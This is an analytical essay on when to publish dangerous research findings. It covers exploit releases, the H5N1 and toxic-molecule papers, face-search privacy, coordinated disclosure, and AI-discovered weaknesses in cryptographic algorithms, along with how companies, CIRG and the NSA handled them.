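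Attempted attacks are also much more common than successful ones. In October 2026 researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks within an hour and hundreds of thousands within two, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). At first nobody could confirm a break-in, partly because a standard defence randomises where a program keeps its data in memory. Then attackers who combined PHP2Shell with an older Linux flaw broke into 25 servers, some reportedly belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account, in which a publication helps attackers who are skilled enough to supply what it leaves out.

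Defenders can learn from exploits too, but often more slowly. Security software uses *detection rules* to recognize the traces an attack leaves. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that, for 33 serious flaws, an exploit was public for a median of 22 days before anybody published the first rule. Security companies may have private rules much earlier, as CrowdStrike did for CopyFail. The paper also presents a way to turn public exploits into detection rules automatically. This could shorten the delay, but it would be impossible if nobody published exploits.

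A publisher's share of the blame can be hard to determine. In June 2026 someone using the name "bikini" began publishing exploits for open-source software without warning its maintainers. The collection, called Exploitarium, soon held more than 30 exploits. The researcher told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, that live exploits were the best way to attract people to the field and that old, repaired flaws were less interesting.

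Another researcher had already found one of the most serious flaws, in a component called libssh2, and the maintainers had accepted a fix on June 12. The details became public on June 17 and an exploit for it appeared in Exploitarium six days later, according to the Russian magazine Xakep's *ИБ-исследователь публикует в Exploitarium эксплоиты для десятков 0-day-уязвимостей* (2026) ("Security researcher publishes exploits for dozens of zero-day flaws in Exploitarium"). An attacker would still have had to adapt the code to each target. One analyst reported real attacks, but Xakep found no other evidence of them.

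Bikini's exploit made the flaw easier to use before any stable release of libssh2 contained the repair, even though bikini did not supply the idea and the code was only part of a method. Publishing bikini after that release could have taught newcomers just as much, so the extra risk brought very little benefit.

### Three contested publications

Outside computer security, misuse has rarely been counted, and arguments about publication depend on judgement. Three well-known cases show how differently those arguments can go.

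In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers argued that their work would help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that it answered sceptics who doubted H5N1 could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that a terrorist or a hostile state would copy the work, or that the virus would escape from a laboratory. Some also doubted that many countries monitored wild viruses closely enough to use the findings.

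In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to prevent the data hazard. The researchers agreed to pause such work, and a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the groups had revised their papers, though its members were divided over Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full that year.

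Nobody is known to have misused the two papers. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have the laboratories to try, and a state that misused them would keep it secret. The dispute drew far more attention to the work than two journal papers would normally get. Its most useful result was probably a set of US rules under which institutions review certain risky research before it begins. By the time a finished paper reaches a journal, withholding it is awkward and the researchers have already taken the laboratory risk.

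The second dispute concerned software from a small American drug-discovery company. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked there, and three co-authors described what happened when the company had the software propose toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The company did this for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. The researchers wanted to warn their profession, which had given little thought to misuse, and admitted that they had not thought about it much themselves. They made none of the molecules and did not publish a list of the new ones.

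Some chemists were unimpressed. A computer prediction is far from a weapon, and Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about drug research, pointed out that anyone intent on mass poisoning could use an existing agent. If he is right, the publication gave abusers little help, but the danger it warned of was also smaller than the headlines suggested. The remaining worry is the idea hazard, because the researchers thought other people with ordinary skills could do the same. The article became a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons, and no misuse has come to light. I think the publication was justified because the audience that needed the warning was specialised, the researchers withheld the dangerous results, and drug companies could respond by controlling access to their tools.

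Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, had a weaker case. In a study published online in 2017 and in a journal in 2018, they trained a program on photographs from a dating site to guess whether people were gay or straight. Shown one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski said they had used widely available methods to show that people's privacy was already in danger. They also said companies and governments were taking an interest in such techniques.

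The American gay rights organisations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study, in which a program guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, junk science and said that it put people at risk. Other researchers, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, argued that the program had probably picked up glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle rather than the shape of the face. The journal's publisher reviewed the study's ethics again before publishing it. A later replication by John Leuner also found that programs could guess sexual orientation from dating photographs, even blurred ones. This supports the original result, but also the suspicion that much of the signal lies outside the face.

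The program is less useful than the 81 per cent figure makes it sound. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a program with that score could classify about 73 per cent of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, it would label about 51 gay men and 249 straight men as gay. But an official who persecutes gay people may not care that most of the men it labels gay are straight, and its results can still get someone arrested. The publicity could also persuade a persecutor that faces reveal sexual orientation, even if they don't. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard leaves out this danger because it covers only true information.

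There was also no fix available to offset the risk. The people most exposed lived in countries where being gay was a crime, and they could not change their faces or expect their governments to protect them. Wang and Kosinski could have told privacy regulators and companies what they had found without publishing a headline result about gay people. They could also have made the same point about photographs using a less sensitive trait.

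### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

Defenders of all these publications could reply that the knowledge would have come out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe split this reply into two claims, that abusers would have worked it out themselves and that another researcher would have published it. They agree that publication is less worrying if abusers could have worked it out themselves, but they think a researcher should ignore what other researchers might publish and ask which decision the whole field should take.

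The most capable abusers often don't need a published demonstration. A government with its own virologists or hackers, for example, may gain nothing from a paper. But people who argue that publication doesn't help abusers tend to use the most capable ones as their example, when most of the harm may come from people with less skill. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups both succeeded in 2011, which shows that other leading laboratories could have done the work, but not that a terrorist group could have.

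The claim that someone else would publish anyway can be true but incomplete. Suppose a group is ready to publish software that copies keys from photographs, and a rival will publish the same thing in six months. Once the software is out, burglars will use it for 20 break-ins a month until lock makers change their products, which takes two years from the day they learn of the method.

| What the group does | Months in which burglars use the software | Break-ins |
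|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 0 to 24 | 480 |
| Says nothing until the rival publishes | 6 to 30 | 480 |
| Warns lock makers privately now, and the rival publishes | 6 to 24 | 360 |

If the group would otherwise have kept quiet, publishing now makes the break-ins happen sooner but doesn't add any, so "someone else would have done it" is a fair defence. If it could have warned the lock makers instead, publishing causes 120 more break-ins. The defence is therefore strong only if nobody would have used the delay, as when nobody can repair the weakness. It is weak for a flaw that one company could fix in a month.

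The argument that others will publish anyway excuses too much when everybody uses it. If each of ten groups publishes because the other nine are about to, all ten can be right about the others, but the field as a whole has still chosen the outcome. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule prevents this, since no group would want the whole field to reason that way. But they go too far when they also apply it to the claim that a paper adds only a little to existing literature. Researchers can't withdraw papers that are already out, and withholding information that abusers already have protects nobody. Researchers should consider what a paper adds when a reader combines it with everything else, since Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem applies here too.

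The argument that abusers would soon have found the weakness themselves also weakens the case for publishing. Defenders with similar skills probably would have found it too, so a demonstration would warn fewer people. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers who could discover how to misuse its platform. The I-XRAY students wrote that every part of their system had been available for years, and also that they wanted to make people aware of it. Both statements were true because most people didn't know about it, and most of those who would want to find a stranger's address must not have known either.

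## Deciding what to publish, whom to tell first, and when

People who find something dangerous can prevent some of the harm by telling the right people first. In the example of the key-copying software, a private warning to lock makers prevented 120 of 480 break-ins. Computer security researchers routinely give such warnings, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It works well for ordinary software flaws, but much less well for face search or weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

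### The steps of coordinated disclosure

The finder first writes privately to whoever can fix the flaw, with enough detail for them to reproduce it. If the finder can't reach them, or the two sides disagree, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can mediate.

The finder then gives them time to repair the flaw, commonly 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to popularise that limit. Without a limit, some companies would leave a flaw unrepaired for years while attackers who had found it on their own kept using it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero shortens the limit to seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

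The public notice comes next. It tells users that the flaw exists, which versions have it and where to get the fix. Technical details come last. If a company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing those details, so that people can install the update. This protects them only partly, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the program that many computers on the Bitcoin network run. The developers confirmed the bug and released corrected versions before anyone announced it, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. The process went smoothly in this case, where one group of developers maintained the program, there was only one bug, and a new version fixed it.

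### Too many flaws, or nobody to fix them

Suppose the maintainers of an open-source program can repair five flaws a month, and someone with a good AI model starts reporting 20 a month. If every report has a 90-day limit, about 15 unrepaired flaws will become public each month after the first three months. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports from Mythos Preview because they were receiving them faster than they could repair the flaws.

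A finder can report the worst flaws first or send a tested repair with each report. A repair saves the maintainers work if they trust it enough to check it quickly. Extending the disclosure deadline is easier, but it gives attackers with similar models longer to find the same flaws. Holding reports back until the maintainers are ready leaves the finder with a growing list of working attacks. If someone stole that list, the maintainers would not know what to repair.

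A weakness in an encryption algorithm takes longer to fix than a software bug. Every program that uses the algorithm correctly has the weakness, so everyone has to switch to a different algorithm. This takes a large organisation years, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would expire long before the work was done.

With face search, the 90 days would never lead to a repair, because no single company controls the weak point and people can't change their faces. Private warnings can still reduce the harm. The finder has to ask who could do something useful with a few weeks' notice.

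### What the I-XRAY students could have done differently

Nguyen and Ardayfio published a video, a description of how the parts fitted together, the names of the main services, and a guide to how people can remove themselves from those services. They withheld their code and did not offer a product. They don't seem to have warned anyone beforehand, although advance notice could have helped several groups.

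| Whom to tell | What they could have done | Why it might not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | Limited rapid, automated searches | It earns money from searches, and competitors sell the same thing |
| People-search sites | Hidden the addresses of people at risk | Many other sites sell the same records |
| Meta | Made the recording light harder to miss | Any camera would do |
| Privacy regulators | Opened investigations | Cases take months or years |
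| Groups that help stalking victims | Helped people remove themselves before the news came out | They reach only some of the people at risk |
| The two strangers on the subway | Agreed or refused to appear | It would have protected only those two |

Telling the companies would probably have achieved little. PimEyes banned the students after the video came out, and might have banned them sooner if they had written to it first. Researchers often avoid warning a company for this reason when its business depends on the thing they object to. Warning victims' groups carried no such risk. The services had been on sale for years, so waiting another month would hardly have harmed the public, and a woman hiding from a former partner could have removed herself from them before millions of people learned about them.

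Naming the services made withholding the code less effective, but how much less depends on the abuser. Looking up one person by hand, with PimEyes and then a people-search site, might take ten minutes, so the withheld code made hardly any difference to a man obsessed with one woman. Doing the same for 1,000 commuters would take about 167 hours, so the missing software was an obstacle to anyone targeting people on that scale. The obstacle was temporary, since the students needed only a few days to write their software and AI systems have become much better at programming since 2024.

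The students could have left out the services' names, but then nobody could have followed the removal guide. Reporters would probably have worked out the names anyway, because PimEyes had been in the news for years. Naming the services was therefore defensible. The timing was harder to defend, because the most vulnerable people got the guide only when everybody else got the idea.

They also left out how often the system failed, which they could have published safely. A table of right names, wrong names and blanks would not have helped stalkers, and it would have kept the organisations that later cited I-XRAY from overstating what it could do.

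### HAWK and a weakened AES, July 2026

Encryption raises the same questions about publication, with larger consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on two algorithms. The first, HAWK, is a *digital signature scheme*, a method that lets a computer check who a message or website comes from. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that future quantum computers could not forge.

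Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and some companies. On July 28 it published a paper with working code and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The attack reduced the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of roughly 67 million. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>, according to The Hacker News (2026). Both attacks are still far beyond what any computer can do.

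The designers could have restored HAWK's strength by doubling the size of its keys, but small size was the main reason to prefer HAWK over its rivals. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reported that they withdrew it from the competition the next day. No company was using HAWK, so none had to change its products.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Anthropic's attack works on seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. But it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second.

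Publishing both attacks in full was right, because neither endangered anyone and other researchers could check them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, why checking was easy for HAWK and hard for AES. Anyone can run the HAWK code on a weakened version that the designers had set as a challenge and see in a few hours whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so experts have to check the calculation of its speed line by line. Mythos Preview had the main idea within about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

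Anthropic held back some other results from the same project because it did not yet fully understand them. These included an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher for small devices. A company can have good reasons to delay publication that have nothing to do with misuse, and outsiders can easily confuse these delays with ones meant to prevent misuse.

### Two announcements in November

Google DeepMind researchers, working with the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria, announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. RSA is one of the oldest ways of encrypting and signing data, and longer keys make it harder to break. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) ("Obsolete encryption cracked in seconds") described both weaknesses.

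The first concerned signature systems that add fixed data to a message before signing it, to make forgery harder. Google's AI agents showed that this gives no protection if the attacker controls at least about half of the signed block, and their method improved on the best earlier attack by a factor of 1,600. The second reduced the computation needed to break each additional key by a factor of about 30 when an attacker breaks many at once.

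Google announced the results openly, and the argument for doing so was strong. Standards bodies had retired 1024-bit keys years before, and the results don't affect keys of 2,048 bits or more, which banks and messaging apps use. So a fix had been available for years. Some old equipment probably still uses the short keys, and its owners are now worse off, but they had many years' warning. The researchers also tested their methods on a 1024-bit problem that others had already solved, so they could check their answer against a known one.

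Anthropic's next release went less smoothly, though it was no more dangerous. It consisted of four papers about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems to resist quantum computers. One paper gave a quantum method for some of those problems that is faster than existing attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For the keys people use, it is far slower than those attacks, which are themselves impractical.

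Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, consists of 21 academic and industry cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such findings. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, since breaking today's encryption would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs.

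The secrecy did not last the full two weeks. On November 25 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that AI companies were almost certainly keeping cryptographic discoveries secret. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's new website four days later, and the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. The engineer had to explain that he was not hinting at anything.

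The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a *hash* (a short code calculated from the words) of one paper's title. Nobody can turn a hash directly back into words, but anyone can guess a title, calculate its hash, and check whether it matches the posted one. By the next morning somebody had the title, according to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

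Critics blamed Anthropic. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to assure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. She also noted the irony that a group set up to give calm advice had added to the panic by announcing that it existed.

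Kobeissi had the stronger argument about this release. Anthropic needed time to have the proofs checked, but it could have said a week earlier that papers were coming and that no system in use was at risk. However, if a company always reassures people when a finding is harmless, they will take its silence to mean that a finding is dangerous. It could avoid this by making the same statement on a fixed schedule whatever it had found, for example that it was testing certain kinds of cryptography and would publish results every quarter.

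### Weaknesses in cryptography that people use

Two days after the lattice papers came out, US security agencies urged faster replacement of existing encryption. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" but called the threat significant. Many readers assumed the warning was about the lattice papers. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that it referred to other weaknesses, which their researchers had found separately and which do not affect the new standards.

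The companies published neither their methods nor the names of the algorithms. The five findings compare as follows.

| Finding | Do people use the algorithm? | What can they switch to? | Can outsiders check the result? | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | Other candidates | Yes, by running the code | Paper and code |
| Seven-round AES, July | No, real AES has at least ten rounds | No need to switch | Yes, with weeks of expert work | Paper and the model's working notes |
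| 1024-bit RSA, November | Probably only in old equipment | Longer keys, long available | Yes, against a solved problem | Both results |
| Lattice papers, November | Yes, but real keys are not at risk | No need to switch now | Yes, by reading the proofs | Four papers |
| Unnamed weaknesses, December | Yes | New standards, which take years to install | No | That the weaknesses exist |

December was different mainly because people depend on the weak algorithms and can't replace them quickly. If HAWK had already been protecting the world's banks, publishing working code about a month after telling its designers would have been reckless. Government involvement doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic had also given the US government advance copies in July and November. The government did have more influence in December, when the companies consulted it closely about what to disclose and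 when.

Withholding the method makes sense only if the secret lasts long enough for people to switch, which will take years. An executive order has brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish switching their own systems by mid-2027. If there is an even chance each year that somebody else finds the same weakness, the chance that it is still secret is 71 per cent after six months but only about 6 per cent by the end of 2030. On that assumption, secrecy would mainly protect organisations that switch quickly, and hospitals, small governments and makers of industrial equipment tend to be slow.

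Even if an organisation switches in time, the encrypted messages it sent beforehand remain exposed, because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them once a method becomes available. A diplomatic cable sent last month may stay at risk forever.

Defenders can also give clues away by protecting themselves. Mowshowitz noted that the day after the agencies' warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used standard for elliptic curve cryptography. The announcements don't prove that P-256 is the weak algorithm, because quantum computers are reason enough to replace it. But someone looking for the weakness would start there, and Google could hardly have protected its users without making a visible change.

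### Whether to slow the research itself

According to press reports, the government wanted limits on the research as well as secrecy about the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with it. Faisal (2026) wrote on December 4, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began online, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

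VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told the agency about faster progress than it expected, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. If they are right, each new discovery gives China more to steal, and a pause would limit the loss.

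The companies announced no pause and defended continued testing, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had agreed to stop. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to keep the models from helping people develop new attacks.

In their defence they cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. The day before, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had welcomed careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies, but objected to slowing the research. She argued that people trust today's algorithms because researchers spent decades trying to break them in public. She also argued that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or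 a few laboratories, so a pause would mainly delay the people who report what they find.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells tools for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. The companies' account provides some evidence for her argument, since two rival laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other. But both are American, have similar models and hire from the same universities, so we can infer little from their timing about how long a less advanced laboratory would need. A foreign government could afford the computing, which cost about $100,000 for each of the July attacks, but it would need a comparable model.

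The NSA's reported terms would have allowed some testing to continue, but they would also have given the results to an agency that might prefer to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. Its conduct in December counts against that suspicion, because it pushed everyone to replace the weak algorithms, and sooner than the companies had expected. A lasting arrangement would still need someone outside the agency to check that it kept pushing for such repairs.

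### What secrecy does to checking

When a company publishes only the existence of a weakness, the public has to trust the company. Green warned that AI models produce many results that look right but aren't, and that human experts often need weeks to tell the difference. A false alarm about encryption could cost billions in hurried replacements. A company might also exaggerate a finding to impress investors or customers, or play it down to avoid regulation.

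In this case, someone outside the companies did check the discovery. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone. But the British agency works closely with the NSA, and the joint statement mentions no independent cryptographers, although several had reviewed the lattice papers only weeks earlier.

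A zero-knowledge proof, like the one Google published in March for its quantum attack, would let the public check the claim without seeing the method. The method might not stay secret for long, since another researcher matched Google's within about two months.

CIRG urged AI companies to report which algorithms they tried to break, which ones they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had argued in November that without this information people may abandon sound algorithms because of rumours, Coin Insider reported. He also wanted companies to let academic cryptographers use their strongest models. That conflicts with the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic are now adding, unless the two companies make exceptions for approved researchers.

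Publishing a list of failed attacks can reveal which algorithms are vulnerable. If a company reported that nine of the ten most widely used algorithms had resisted its attacks, readers would suspect the tenth had not. The company could avoid this by reporting only on algorithms that are not yet in use, where a gap in the list would do little harm, or by giving the full list to a group like CIRG and publishing it after the vulnerable algorithms have been replaced.

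### Who reviews these decisions

Few people outside the organisations that make these discoveries can stop them from publishing. Those who can review a decision usually see only some of the cases, and often see them late.

University ethics boards review research on people before it begins. A board could have asked Nguyen and Ardayfio why they were identifying strangers who had not agreed to take part, and might have required them to get consent, as the Carnegie Mellon team did for its test on passers-by. It would have given much less weight to the risk of stalkers copying the method, because US federal rules tell these boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. Many projects never reach a board because they are not formal university research or because a company runs them. No published account of I-XRAY describes an ethics review.

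Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that AI researchers, like biologists working with dangerous organisms, assess the risk of misuse at the start of a project, when it is still easy to change direction. They recognised that this is difficult because much AI research develops general abilities. An engineer improving a model's mathematics in 2025 could not easily have told an ethics board that the work would lead to attacks on internet encryption.

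Conferences review a finding after the work is done. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, has advised authors to warn the makers of affected systems 45 to 90 days before publication, and can reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, another of the main conferences, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work since 2025. It also expects them to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them, so its rules encourage openness as well as attention to harm. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors who release models or data with a high risk of misuse to describe their safeguards.

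These rules influence academics who need the publication, but not people who don't want a place on the programme. Researchers also often post a paper online before conference reviewers have read it. Nguyen announced I-XRAY on social media, and Anthropic published its attacks on its own website, so a conference's refusal to print them would not have kept them from the public.

Company security teams can act earlier and with full information. Google stated in 2019 that it reviewed AI research for possible abuse before sharing it, weighing the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk. Such a team can hold back a paper, remove the most dangerous part or arrange a private warning. But its members work for the company, which may want credit for a discovery or want to keep a profitable one to itself. They also cannot control what a competitor publishes.

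CIRG is more independent because its members take part as individuals, not for their employers. It can tell a company that a finding is less serious than it looks, advise the company on whom to warn, and explain the result to the public, which it did well with the lattice papers. It cannot make a company share a finding or follow its advice, and it can do nothing about a discovery it hasn't been told about.

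Governments have the most power over these decisions, though less than people often suppose. A government can classify its own research and refuse to fund work it considers too dangerous. It can also press companies privately. VandeHei reported that the NSA has slowed some unreleased AI models this way. Stopping a private researcher from publishing is harder. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, but gave way within months after protests. Under an arrangement made in the early 1980s, researchers could voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

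American courts are very reluctant to let the government ban a publication in advance, and a ban would have no effect on a researcher in another country. One such researcher, André Schrottenloher, works in France and published a method like the one Google was keeping secret.
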